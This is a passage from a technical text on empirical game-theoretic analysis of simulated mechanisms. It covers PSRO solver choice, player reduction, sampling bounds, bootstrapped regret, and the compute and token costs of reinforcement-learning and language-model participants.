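A new strategy can beat the current solution and still leave the next one further from equilibrium. Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman showed this in 2010 with a symmetric two-player game of four strategies. The following payoffs, chosen here for illustration, reproduce the regrets in their example:

| Own strategy | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 |
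|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Suppose the table starts with strategy 1 and the analyst adds the others in numerical order. With strategy 1 alone, both players earn 1, but either could earn 4 by switching to strategy 4, so the regret is 3. When the analyst adds strategy 2, both players use it and earn 2, but either could earn 6 by switching to strategy 4, so the regret rises to 4. With strategy 3 added, both earn 3 and either could earn 8 by switching, so the regret rises to 5. The regret falls to 0 only when the analyst adds strategy 4.

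Each added strategy earned more than the one before it, yet an analyst tracking regret would have seen the search get worse until the last step. Strategy 4 is the best response to strategy 1, and adding it first ends the search immediately. A learner that accepts any improvement could add the intermediate strategies first, so extra training in an early round may make several later rounds unnecessary.

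Even an exact best response can be a poor addition. Smith and colleagues give an example based on rock-paper-scissors. One player has two imperfect strategies, one of which mostly plays scissors. The opponent has learned to play rock against that one and paper against the other. In the equilibrium of the game limited to these strategies, the opponent plays rock and paper equally often, so the first player's best response is paper. Adding paper helps little, because the first player already had a strategy that does well against each of the opponent's, and even with paper the player still cannot form the equilibrium of the full game.

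Their remedy uses the estimates of each move's value that the opponent's two strategies learned in training. The rock strategy's estimate is very low for paper, the paper strategy's is very low for rock, and both are moderately high for scissors. An opponent that acts on the average of these estimates plays scissors. The best response is rock, which does complete the set. In a simplified form of poker and a game about harvesting apples, this method and a related one found solutions at least as good as standard PSRO's with much less training.

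### Choosing the opponents to train against

The *meta-strategy solver* is the part of PSRO that turns the current table into a training target. These are the main options:

| Solver | The new strategy trains against | What this guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | An equilibrium of the current table | Leaving a profitable deviation from the current solution |
| Latest only | The newest strategy | Training against opponents that are out of date |
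| Uniform | All strategies so far, equally often | Forgetting how to beat old strategies |
| Projected replicator dynamics | A mixture in which every strategy keeps a minimum share | Fitting the response to one exact equilibrium |
| Regularised replicator dynamics | A mixture from a replicator run that stops early | The same, to a degree the analyst can set |
| Minimum regret | The mixture with the least regret in the base game | Targets that are stable only within the table |

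With the Nash solver, PSRO is double oracle with learned responses. It has the same guarantee as double oracle in finite games, as long as the learner has some chance of finding a profitable deviation whenever one exists. Its weakness is overfitting, because the early equilibrium reflects only a handful of strategies, and a response that beats it may do poorly against others.

Training against only the latest strategy can produce cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, rock leads to paper, paper to scissors, and scissors back to rock. The uniform solver avoids this by keeping old opponents in the target, which reproduces a classical procedure called fictitious play. But it gives a poor early strategy as much weight as a good recent one, so the learner spends time training against strategies that no sensible participant would use.

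The replicator solvers are a compromise. The projected version, which Lanctot and colleagues proposed in their original PSRO paper, gives every strategy a minimum share so that the learner also meets strategies outside the equilibrium. If everyone bids 0.3 in the equilibrium of the auction table, a minimum share of 5 per cent would make the target 90 per cent 0.3, 5 per cent 0.5 and 5 per cent 0.7. The regularised version, from Wang and Wellman, stops the dynamics as soon as regret within the table falls below a threshold. In the earlier replicator run for the auction, regret was 5.0 at the start, 2.9 after two steps and 2.2 after three. A threshold of 2.5 would stop the run after the third step, and the new bidder would train against rivals who bid 0.3 with probability 57 per cent, 0.5 with 40 per cent and 0.7 with 3 per cent.

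The minimum-regret target also accounts for strategies outside the table. In the four-strategy game, once strategies 1, 2 and 3 are available, the Nash solver picks strategy 3, with a regret of 5, while the minimum-regret solver picks strategy 1, with a regret of 3. This lowest achievable regret cannot rise when the table grows, because the old mixtures remain available. To compute it, the analyst has to search the base game for deviations from many mixtures, which takes the most computation of any part of the analysis. A variant called Anytime PSRO computes it for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

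### Evidence on which solver works best

Many published comparisons of solvers are unreliable because they judge each solver by its own target. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, demonstrate the problem with a symmetric zero-sum game in which the payoffs are:

| Own strategy | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
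| A | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Both the Nash and the uniform solver start with A and add C, its best response. The Nash target is then C alone, which has a regret of 2 because B would earn 2 against it. The uniform target is half A and half C, which has a regret of 1.5 because C would earn 1.5 against it. By this measure the uniform solver is ahead, although both have found the same strategies. In the next round the Nash solver adds B and reaches the equilibrium, while the uniform solver finds C again and adds nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend one fixed measure for all solvers, ideally the lowest regret that any mixture of the discovered strategies can achieve.

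*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used that measure to compare solvers with equal amounts of training simulation. The largest test was a 13-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game in which players spend cards from their hands to win prize cards. The table gives average estimates over four runs, and lower is better. AlphaRank is a solver based on evolutionary dynamics, and NeuPL is a version of PSRO that stores all its strategies in one neural network.

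| Method | After 19.2 million steps | After 76.8 million | After 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| NeuPL with AlphaRank | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |
| AlphaRank | 0.459 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| Nash | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| Uniform | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.366 |

Projected replicator dynamics, designed to improve on Nash, did worse than Nash throughout. Anytime PSRO did much better than Nash early on but about the same by the end. The final gaps between AlphaRank, Anytime PSRO and Nash are smaller than the variation between runs, so the experiment does not establish a ranking among them.

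Zhang and colleagues prove that for any solver of the usual kind, which uses only the payoffs in the current table, some game exists in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches it only after adding every strategy. The solver chooses its target without information about payoffs outside the table, so in an unfavourable game the best response beats that target and is useful for nothing else. In a game with 100 strategies whose equilibrium uses only one of them, such a solver may need 99 additions, while one with more information needs at most three. The games in the proof are built to defeat a particular solver, and a simulated market is unlikely to be that unfavourable.

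Global PSRO judges a new strategy by how much it improves the whole set. In each round it forms several targets, one from an ordinary solver and the rest at random, and trains a response to each. It then estimates the lowest regret achievable if each candidate were added to the set, and keeps the candidate with the lowest figure. In the four-strategy game, suppose imperfect training had produced both strategy 2 and strategy 4 as responses to strategy 1. Adding strategy 2 leaves the lowest achievable regret at 3, while adding strategy 4 reduces it to 0, so Global PSRO keeps strategy 4. It also adds the strongest deviation it found while making these estimates, so the set gains two strategies per round.

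Most of the advantage disappeared when the experimenters chose among the candidates at random or trained only one, so selection accounts for much of the improvement. In Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, the plain Nash solver did as well or slightly better, because a small table soon covers most of the game.

All these results come from two-player zero-sum games, but few mechanisms fit that description. Buyers and sellers both gain from a trade, and sellers on a platform can all end up poorer. The lowest achievable regret is much harder to compute outside two-player zero-sum games, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. There may also be several equilibria with different consequences for the regulator or platform, and the choice of solver can influence which one the search reaches. Getting the same forecast from two different solvers is therefore better evidence than getting it twice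 from the solver thought to be best.

Bighashdel and colleagues describe experiments by Wang and Wellman in which changing the learner's goal steered the search towards outcomes with higher total welfare. This is useful for finding out whether a good equilibrium exists, but it would bias a forecast, because real sellers have no reason to explore strategies for the sake of everyone's welfare.

Some researchers reward new strategies for being different from the existing ones. On the same Goofspiel game, Zhang and colleagues found that one such method reduced the final figure from 0.230 to 0.149 with the uniform solver but raised it from 0.193 to 0.211 with the Nash solver. Variety alone is therefore an unreliable guide to which strategies participants would adopt.

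### Self-play and independent learning

An analyst can also let participants learn through self-play, in which a learner practises against its own current strategy. This requires no game model, payoff table or solver, so it is a simple first attempt. DeepMind's Go programs showed that self-play can produce very strong play in a two-player contest. In games where strategies beat one another in a cycle, however, the learner's strategy may keep changing without getting any closer to an equilibrium.

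Independent learning gives each participant its own learner and trains them all at once. Each learner treats the others as part of its environment, so its problem keeps changing as they improve. The simulated firms described earlier, which adjusted prices according to past profit, learned this way. The approach suits simulations with many different participants, for which a full payoff table would be too large to build.

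Training may stop because the learners have reached an equilibrium, or because they have all become slow to change. To tell these apart, the analyst can replace one participant with a new learner and train it while everyone else's strategy stays fixed. If the new learner earns noticeably more than the participant it replaced, the apparent outcome was not stable. This check is a single round of PSRO's search, and it is often practical even when running the whole loop is not.

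### Different uses of a population

Researchers use "population-based" for methods with quite different purposes. In *population-based training* in the narrow sense, the population is a set of learners working on the same task with different settings, such as how strongly each one reacts to new experience. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, which ranks the learners at regular intervals, replaces the bottom quarter with copies of the top quarter, and slightly alters the copies' settings. Good settings spread through the population, and they can change during training.

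Frequent copying favours quick gains. Lowering the learning rate, for instance, often improves results immediately but makes it harder to find anything better later. After several rounds of copying, all the learners may be refining the same mediocre solution. Doulazmi and colleagues report that the method can eventually fall behind random search, in which each learner keeps its initial settings throughout. In their simulated robot-control tasks, they got better long-run results by dividing 32 learners into four groups that copied at different intervals.

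For a simulated mechanism, this kind of population is best used in step 2 of PSRO, where it can help find a stronger response to a fixed set of opponents. It is a poor model of the market itself because, if the learners were the sellers, copying the best earners would remove rare strategies that might become profitable again once everyone had adopted the same strategy.

A *league* is a population of opponents with different training goals. Some members train to be strong in general, while others may train only to find weaknesses in the current leader, which then has to learn to defend against them. DeepMind's StarCraft II system used an elaborate search of this type. The aim is usually a single strategy that can compete with every earlier version. A league therefore suits a platform that wants to stress-test a rule against the most capable manipulator it can produce. It is less useful for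 estimating how many sellers would manipulate, because the designer chooses the mix of members to train the leader.

PSRO's population is the growing list of strategies in the table. Old strategies stay on the list, and the solver sets each one's weight. Bighashdel and colleagues therefore class PSRO as a form of population-based training. For forecasting, its advantage over the other two is that the final table yields a mixture of strategies and an estimate of that mixture's regret.

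Training against a population does not always help. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) tested it in a cooperative game where observers spot moving targets and drones chase them. One group of agents learned independently, while another trained with partners drawn from a rotating pool that used three different learning algorithms. Both groups then played with partners trained by a fourth algorithm. Agents trained with the rotating pool earned an average reward of 174.5, compared with 129.4 for independent learners, but the standard deviations were 180.3 and 153.7, and LeRoy and Kolb did not consider the difference significant. Training with the pool also took three times as many steps.

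The results were so noisy that the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, and the higher average is consistent with one. The experiment also tested cooperation with strangers, which is a different problem from finding ways to exploit a rule. It does show that independent learners can cope with unfamiliar partners without special preparation. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that partners who are still learning already provide the variety that the pool was meant to add.

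### Language models as authors of strategies

A language model can also replace the learner. PSRO can use a response from any source, and Bighashdel and colleagues list search, planning and evolutionary algorithms as alternatives to reinforcement learning. The analyst would give the model the mechanism's rules, a description of what a participant can observe and do, and a summary of the strategies already in the table. The model would write a new strategy as a short program, and the simulator would measure its payoff against the current target.

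Using a language model to propose strategies could help most where trial and error is weak. Suppose fake reviews work only if a seller opens ten accounts, ages them for a month and spreads the reviews over several weeks. A reinforcement learner that tries actions at random will almost never complete the sequence, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. A language model may have learned the scheme from descriptions of real fraud and be able to write it down in one attempt. A regulator can also read the strategy and ask whether real sellers could do the same.

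The proposals need the same test as any other strategy. A scheme that sounds clever may lose money, and a program that earns a lot may be exploiting a bug in the simulator. The analyst should give a reinforcement learner the same target and a similar amount of computation for a fair comparison, then score both on simulation runs that neither has used for improvement. The analyst should also report how many proposals the model made, since the best of 500 noisy results will look profitable even if none of the strategies is.

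A language model that misses the most profitable response does less harm when it is used to write strategies than when it is used as a simulated participant. If none of those strategies earns more than serving honestly, the simulator records no improvement and the search can continue with another method.

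## How many simulation runs are needed, and what they cost

The cost of an analysis depends on how many profiles the analyst simulates, how many runs each profile gets, how many new strategies need training, and how many mechanisms are under comparison:

total cost = mechanisms × (profiles × runs per profile × cost of one run + strategies trained × cost of training one)

Most of these quantities multiply each other, so a few modest choices can add up to an impossible budget.

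### Counting the profiles

If N interchangeable participants each choose among S strategies, the number of distinct profiles is

(N + S − 1)! / (N! × (S − 1)!)

With symmetry, three bidders and three strategies give ten profiles, which are the rows of the auction table. Ten participants and five strategies give 1,001 profiles. Without symmetry, they would give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million.

Suppose the analyst runs each of the 1,001 profiles 20 times. One run of the supply-chain tournament took seven CPU-hours in a 2005 study that Wellman and colleagues describe. At that rate the table takes 1,001 × 20 × 7 = 140,140 CPU-hours, which is 16 years on one processor or six days on a thousand. This covers only one mechanism and no search for new strategies. A simulator that took one second per run would fill the same table in under six hours on one processor, so making the simulator faster is often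 the best way to save money.

The number of profiles also rises steeply as the search adds strategies. A sixth strategy would triple the table to 3,003 profiles. Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012), in *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, calculate that 15 participants with 15 strategies form over 77 million profiles, which would take more than two years to simulate at one second each. They also cite a study of double auctions with 20 traders, in which three strategies required 231 profiles and a fourth would have added 1,540.

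### Replacing ten participants with four

*Deviation-preserving reduction* approximates a large game by a smaller one. In a four-player version of the ten-participant game, each player counts as one participant when the analyst works out its own payoff, and treats each of the other three players as a block of three participants. That makes 1 + 3 × 3 = 10. Suppose that two of the four players use strategy A, one uses B and one uses C. The analyst gets their payoffs from these simulations of the full game:

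| Payoff needed | The other three players | Profile to simulate |
|---|---|---|
| To a player using A | A, B, C | 4 use A, 3 use B, 3 use C |
| To the player using B | A, A, C | 6 use A, 1 uses B, 3 use C |
| To the player using C | A, A, B | 6 use A, 3 use B, 1 uses C |

Three other players, each choosing among five strategies, can form 35 combinations. The analyst simulates each combination with each of the five strategies the remaining player might use, which makes 175 full-game profiles instead of 1,001. At 20 runs per profile, computing time falls from 140,140 to 24,500 CPU-hours.

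Hierarchical reduction, an older method, can misrepresent participants' incentives because it makes each block of participants switch strategy together. Wiedenbeck and Wellman describe agents who pay to create links in a network that benefits everyone connected to it. An agent who stopped paying would save the cost and still enjoy the network, but if a whole block stopped, the network might collapse. Hierarchical reduction can therefore produce an equilibrium in which everyone pays, even though each agent would rather let the others pay. Deviation-preserving reduction avoids this error because only one participant switches at a time. Sampling error aside, a profile in which everyone uses the same strategy is an equilibrium of the reduced game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the full one.

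For mixed equilibria, the reduction is only an approximation, which assumes that payoffs change smoothly with the number of participants using each strategy. For example, a platform might audit all ten of its sellers once five of them game the score. The four-player version includes profiles with four and six gaming sellers but none with five, so the table cannot show whether the audit starts at five or six. An equilibrium near that threshold could be badly wrong. The reduction can also be inaccurate for equilibria that mix more strategies than it has players, because none of its profiles includes all those strategies together.

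Wiedenbeck and Wellman tested deviation-preserving and hierarchical reduction on games with 12 agents and six strategies. They measured the distance between the equilibrium mixtures of the reduced and full games, where 0 means identical mixtures and 1.41 is the distance between two different pure strategies. In congestion games, the average distance was 0.022 for a four-player deviation-preserving reduction and 0.117 for the hierarchical method. In a simulated credit network, where agents decide whom to lend to, the distances were 0.640 for the deviation-preserving reduction and 0.860 for the hierarchical method. With six players, the hierarchical method did better on the credit network, at 0.467 against 0.564. An analyst who uses the reduction should therefore test the final candidate equilibrium in the full game.

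### From payoff error to equilibrium error

If every payoff in the empirical game is within ε of its true value, the apparent gain from a switch can be wrong by as much as 2ε, because the payoff before the switch may be ε too low and the payoff after it ε too high. Every equilibrium of the restricted game, which has the true payoffs, therefore has a regret of at most 2ε in the empirical game. Conversely, any profile with a regret of at most 2ε in the empirical game has a regret of at most 4ε in the restricted game.

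If every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, an analyst must keep all profiles with an estimated regret of up to 2ε to be sure of keeping every true equilibrium. Some of these profiles may have a true regret of up to 4ε, because true regret can exceed estimated regret by up to 2ε (Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald, 2022, *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*). In the three-bidder auction, the margin of 7.3 in favour of everyone bidding 0.3 would survive an error of 3.6 in every payoff, but errors of 0.05 could eliminate the margin of 0.1 against everyone bidding 0.5.

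*Hoeffding's inequality* gives the number of runs per profile that guarantees a chosen ε:

m ≥ c² × ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

Here c is the range of possible results from a single run, K is the number of payoffs in the table, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one estimate is off by more than ε. In the ten-participant game, a participant playing any one of the five strategies can face 715 combinations of rivals' strategies, so K is 3,575. To estimate every payoff to within 5 per cent of c, with 95 per cent confidence, the analyst needs 2,375 runs per profile. At seven CPU-hours a run, this takes 16.6 million CPU-hours. The four-player reduction has 175 payoffs and needs 1,771 runs for each, or 2.2 million CPU-hours.

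The number of runs depends most on the precision required. Halving the error margin ε quadruples the number of runs, while raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent adds only about 14 per cent. The number of payoffs also has little effect on the runs needed per profile, because it appears inside a logarithm.

Hoeffding's formula assumes the worst about noise, as if results could jump between the two ends of the range from one run to the next. *Bennett's inequality* also uses the variance v, the average squared distance of a result from its mean, taken for the noisiest payoff in the table:

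m ≥ 2 × ln(2K/δ) × (c/(3ε) + v/ε²)

If the standard deviation (the square root of v) is a tenth of the range, the requirement for the full table falls from 2,375 runs to 254. With the largest possible variance, Bennett's formula requires slightly more runs than Hoeffding's. The analyst rarely knows the variance in advance, so Mishra and colleagues use a version that estimates it from the same runs and adds a margin for error in that estimate.

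### What 20 runs can show

These guarantees hold for any game within the stated limits, so they usually overstate the possible error in a particular game. Wellman and colleagues show this with an auction small enough to solve exactly. Two bidders compete for two goods, and each offers either 30 or 70 per cent of a good's value to them. With 20 runs per profile and a known variance, Bennett's inequality guarantees only that each estimated payoff is within about 5.63 of its true value. By the rule above, the equilibrium of the empirical game could have a true regret of more than 11.

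They also estimated the regret by *bootstrapping*, which reuses the existing runs to estimate how much the result would vary with new ones. For each profile, the computer draws 20 payoffs at random from the 20 recorded, allowing repeats, and averages them. The averages form a slightly different payoff table, which the computer uses to recalculate the regret of the original equilibrium. Across 50 such tables, the mean regret was 0.24 and the 95 per cent level was 0.72, compared with a true regret of 0.01.

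The 5.63 is a limit on payoff errors that holds in advance with 95 per cent probability, while the 0.72 estimates how large the regret might be given the data collected. The 0.01 was partly luck. Wellman and colleagues report that bootstrapped regret often matches true regret well in tests, so 0.72 is the more useful figure for deciding whether to do more runs.

Bootstrapping cannot reveal an event that is not in the data. If a market crash happens in one run in a hundred, there is about an 82 per cent chance that a set of 20 runs will contain no crash, in which case no resampled table will contain one either. When rare losses matter, the analyst should make the simulator produce more of them, then reduce their weight in the results to match their real frequency.

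### Getting more information from each run

A strategy can look good because its runs happened to have favourable conditions. *Control variates* correct for this with a measurable source of luck whose true average is known. In the supply-chain tournament the main source was customer demand. For each run, the analyst calculates

adjusted payoff = payoff − b × (demand in this run − average demand)

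where b is the estimated effect of one unit of demand on the payoff. If demand was ten units above average and each unit adds 3 to the payoff, the analyst subtracts 30. This reduced the number of runs needed in the supply-chain study by up to 50 per cent. In general the saving equals the square of the correlation between payoff and control variable, so halving the runs takes a correlation of about 0.7. For the reduced ten-participant game, a saving of that size would cut the cost from 24,500 to 12,250 CPU-hours.

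*Progressive sampling with pruning* saves runs by simulating a small batch for every profile, then continuing only with the profiles that need more. After each batch, the analyst calculates how large the payoff errors might be and stops simulating profiles whose payoffs are already accurate enough or that almost certainly play no part in an equilibrium. The remaining profiles get a larger batch, and the process repeats.

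*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, 2021) compared pruning with equal sampling, which gives every profile the same number of runs. The tests used artificial two-player games with payoffs between −10 and 10, plus noise. In the largest congestion games, equal sampling needed about 30.5 million samples to guarantee errors below 0.125 under Hoeffding's inequality, while pruning used 16.5 million and guaranteed errors below 0.08. In the smallest, pruning used 370,000 samples and equal sampling needed 170,000, because there were few strategies to prune and pruning's four growing batches could total 3.75 times as many samples as equal sampling.

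Pruning also failed in Grab the Dollar, a game where two players choose when to reach for a prize. Many of its profiles have identical payoffs, so the algorithm could rule out very few. A platform that pays the same bonus to every seller above a threshold could cause the same problem.

Mishra and colleagues show that the guarantee of the original rule for discarding profiles with high regret covers only exact pure equilibria of the empirical game. Solvers often return approximate equilibria, and some games have no exact pure equilibria. The estimates for a discarded profile also stay as rough as they were when sampling stopped. Mishra and colleagues' corrected rules cover approximate equilibria, and one version also covers mixed equilibria. In some experiments, these rules needed up to 50 per cent fewer simulations than an algorithm that dropped only well-estimated profiles.

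### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to fix ε in advance and sample until the bounds reach it. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they look good is unsafe, because each check is another chance for them to look good through noise alone. Areyan Viqueira therefore divided the accepted 5 per cent probability of error equally among four batches, giving each 1.25 per cent. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) shows that, with a well-chosen schedule, the option to stop early adds little to the sampling required. In the worst case, the extra factor grows only with log log(c/ε).

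A regulator or platform usually cares less about ε than about whether more runs could change its decision. It could stop once the 95 per cent level of bootstrapped regret is below the smallest gain participants would bother to pursue and all the remaining candidate equilibria lead to the same choice. If real value falls in one candidate equilibrium but not in another, low regret alone does not justify stopping.

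The last runs are also better used on the candidate than on the whole table. If the 175-profile table points to a mixture of strategies, the analyst can test it by drawing the strategies of nine participants from that mixture in each run and giving the tenth participant one strategy to try. Testing all five strategies this way requires five averages. At 200 runs each, they take 5 × 200 × 7 = 7,000 CPU-hours, whereas another 20 runs for every profile in the table would take 24,500. If the standard deviation is a tenth of the payoff range, the typical error of each average is 0.7 per cent of the range with 200 runs, compared with 2.2 per cent with 20. Because these runs use all ten participants, they also expose mistakes caused by the player reduction.

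### Training new strategies

Training a strategy usually takes far more simulation than measuring its payoff. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) ran PSRO for 100 rounds on two-player poker games, training each player for 10,000 episodes per round, or two million episodes in total. For simple pursuit and competition games between two teams, they used 50 rounds with 50,000 episodes per team, or five million in total. If every episode took seven CPU-hours, as in the supply-chain tournament, two million would take 14 million CPU-hours. An analyst with a simulator that slow would have to use hand-written strategies, a much smaller search or a faster approximation of the simulator.

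With a fast simulator, training can take little computing time. *UC-PSRO* (2026) reports eight rounds of PSRO with 200 simulated agents in about five hours on one consumer graphics processor (GPU). But such a short run may establish little. In the same study, an early test suggested that the UC-PSRO strategies were about ten times harder to exploit than those of a standard learner, but both had learned to avoid the task because of a flawed reward. After the researchers corrected the reward, the two scores were −0.39 ± 1.08 and 0.24 ± 0.31 over 20 episodes each, too close and too noisy to tell apart.

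Larger games take more compute. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) used 72 GPU-hours to train each basic strategy for its large games, and up to 6,720 GPU-hours for the whole experiment. It did not use PSRO, but a PSRO search that added 20 strategies to a payoff table, at 72 GPU-hours each, would take 1,440 GPU-hours for one mechanism.

Published budgets are hard to compare because some leave out the simulations that fill the payoff table. Zhang and colleagues include both training and payoff estimation, and count their budgets in simulator steps, each a single move. For example, 100 million steps run one after another would take about 28 hours at one millisecond per step, and more than three years at one second per step.

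Sharing simulations between learners can reduce the number needed for training. Standard PSRO runs separate simulations for each player's learner. Bighashdel and colleagues instead record one set of episodes in which everyone follows the current mixture, and train all the learners on it. With two players, this halves the number of training episodes. The method worked in Kuhn poker, but in the larger Leduc poker the strategies stopped improving too early. The recordings contained too few of the unusual moves a learner needs to see to find a profitable deviation.

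They got much closer to ordinary PSRO by making players follow the strategy under training half the time while recording. Their theorem for this approach allows extra regret of 2Rδ, where R is the payoff range and δ is the share of such exploration. The setting that worked best was δ = 1/2, where the extra regret equals the entire payoff range and the theorem therefore guarantees nothing. The evidence for the approach comes from experiments with small games. Sharing would also save nothing for ten interchangeable sellers, since one learner per round already serves all of them.

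### The price of language-model participants

When language models play the participants, most of the cost comes from tokens, the word fragments providers charge for. Each decision usually requires sending the model the rules and the history so far. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), a simulation of sellers and buyers, passes the full conversation to the model at every turn. If every turn adds the same amount of text, doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total input tokens.

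In this example, the same ten participants each make 50 decisions per run. The rules take 1,000 tokens, each decision adds 500 to the history, and the model writes 300 tokens per decision. Over a run, each participant therefore reads 662,500 tokens and writes 15,000. The table below uses the prices for GPT-5.6 Luna in *E2SIM* (2026) and those for Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). With caching, the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less to read it again.

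| Model | Cost of one run | 175 profiles, 20 runs each | 1,001 profiles, 20 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, with caching | $0.37 | $1,300 | $7,400 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, without caching | $1.51 | $5,300 | $30,100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with caching | $5.55 | $19,400 | $111,100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without caching | $29.50 | $103,300 | $590,600 |

Providers also charge for the text a model generates while reasoning, even if the simulation never uses it. If Luna generated 3,000 tokens per decision instead of 300, a run with caching would cost $1.99, more than five times as much.

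Published costs vary just as widely. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), Shah, Zhu and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions with over 5,000 GPT-4o bidders for less than $400, or under 40 cents an auction. A full run of the evolving society in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) cost about $38 at GPT-5-mini prices, partly because the history grew as the simulation went on. In *FutureSim* (2026), where agents work through a long replay of world events, a run cost about $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus. At $50 a run, even the reduced table of 3,500 runs would cost $175,000.

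Human participants cost more per decision than the cheaper models. People in the self-report study earned $30 for 258 answers, or about 12 cents per answer, not counting bonuses and recruitment fees. At that rate, the 500 decisions in one run of the example would cost about $60, and strategic decisions would probably take people longer than survey questions.

Simulating a large population costs less if the model is queried for only some of the agents. *APS* (2026) groups similar agents, queries a few from each group and some unusual individuals, and estimates the rest. For ten million agents over eight rounds, this cut model calls from 80 million to about 210,000 and running time from 9.56 days to 26.64 hours. However, individual agents ended up in the same position as in the full simulation only 54 per cent of the time. That may be acceptable for estimating average opinion, but it is risky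 when one unusual seller's trick could spread to everyone else.

Having language models write strategies as programs costs far less, because the models use tokens once per strategy instead of at every decision. The thousands of runs needed to fill the payoff table then require only ordinary computing. This approach does not work for studying how the language models themselves would behave in the market.

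### Several mechanisms

Ten candidate mechanisms need ten payoff tables, unless some data can be reused across mechanisms. At 24,500 CPU-hours each, the tables would take 245,000 CPU-hours, and running a strategy search for each mechanism would also multiply the training compute by ten. A joint guarantee covering all ten mechanisms makes K in Hoeffding's formula ten times larger, which raises the requirement for the full ten-participant game from 2,375 to 2,835 runs per profile.

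The analyst can avoid much of this computation by screening the mechanisms first. Five runs per profile for all ten mechanisms would take 61,250 CPU-hours, and another 15 for the best three would take 55,125. The total of 116,375 is less than half the original budget. With only five runs, however, the analyst may eliminate the best mechanism because of noise, and so should keep any candidate whose estimated result is within the margin of error of the third-best.

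## Checking whether the search missed a profitable strategy

A search ends with a profile and an estimate of its regret, say 0.02. The estimate covers only the strategies in the table and any that the last learner found. Adding strategies can raise a profile's regret but never lower it, so the true regret in the base game may be much higher.

Wang and colleagues show how large the difference can be with a symmetric zero-sum game:

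| Own strategy | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose the search has found only strategies 1 and 2. Strategy 2 earns more than strategy 1 against either one, so the solver has both players use it and reports a regret of zero. In the full game, either player could gain 5 by switching to strategy 3. If both used strategy 1 instead, the most either could gain by switching would be 2. The exact solution to the small table therefore has more regret in the full game than a profile the solver rejected.

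A learner that finds no improvement may be too weak to find one. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek study, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), teams of simulated hiders and seekers competed in an arena with movable objects. According to *AgentGarten* (2026), hiders were building shelters after roughly 25 million episodes, but seekers used ramps against them only after another 75 million. Anyone who stopped training at 60 million episodes could have concluded that shelters were safe.

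Progress can also level off well short of an equilibrium. When Smith and colleagues ran standard PSRO and their own variant on an apple-harvesting game, both seemed to settle after about 25 rounds. Standard PSRO stayed there, while the variant kept improving and nearly solved the game.

### Train new best responses

The most direct test, suggested earlier for independent learning, is to replace one participant with a new learner and see whether it can earn more. This learner should use a different algorithm from those in the search, several random seeds and a larger training budget.

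*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) presents such a test for large games, where computing an exact best response is infeasible. It trains an opponent against a fixed strategy by combining reinforcement learning with search, which looks ahead through possible moves. In small games, the opponent won almost as much as an exact best response would. In large games, the opponent learned to exploit even an agent built with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning board games through self-play.

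Some algorithms already train best responses during the search. *ApproxED* (2023) does this for games with continuous choices, such as prices or times. One version keeps several candidate responses for each player and trains them to find gains while it trains the profile to remove those gains. The final profile has been trained against those particular responses, so the check still needs learners that took no part in the search.

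Training needs to be repeated with different random seeds because its outcome depends on luck. If a learner has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a profitable scheme in any one run, five runs will all miss it 59 per cent of the time. It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. But more runs won't help if the learner cannot express the scheme. For example, a learner that sets one price per day cannot discover a scheme that depends on changing prices by the hour.

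The candidate equilibrium fails the test if a new learner earns, say, 9.8 compared with the equilibrium payoff of 9, and the gain holds up on simulation runs not used in training. The analyst then adds the new strategy to the table, solves the game again and tests the new candidate in the same way.

A learner that earns only 8.2 has failed in a different way, because it could have earned 9 by copying the participant it replaced. Its result doesn't show whether a better strategy exists. The analyst should improve the learner until it at least matches the existing payoff. This can take a lot of tuning. Smith and colleagues sampled 300 combinations of training settings for each of their games.

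Even if competent learners find no profitable deviation, the candidate is only a resource-bounded equilibrium, because a larger or different search might find one. The analyst should therefore report the algorithms, seeds and budgets used.

### Pool the strategies from every run

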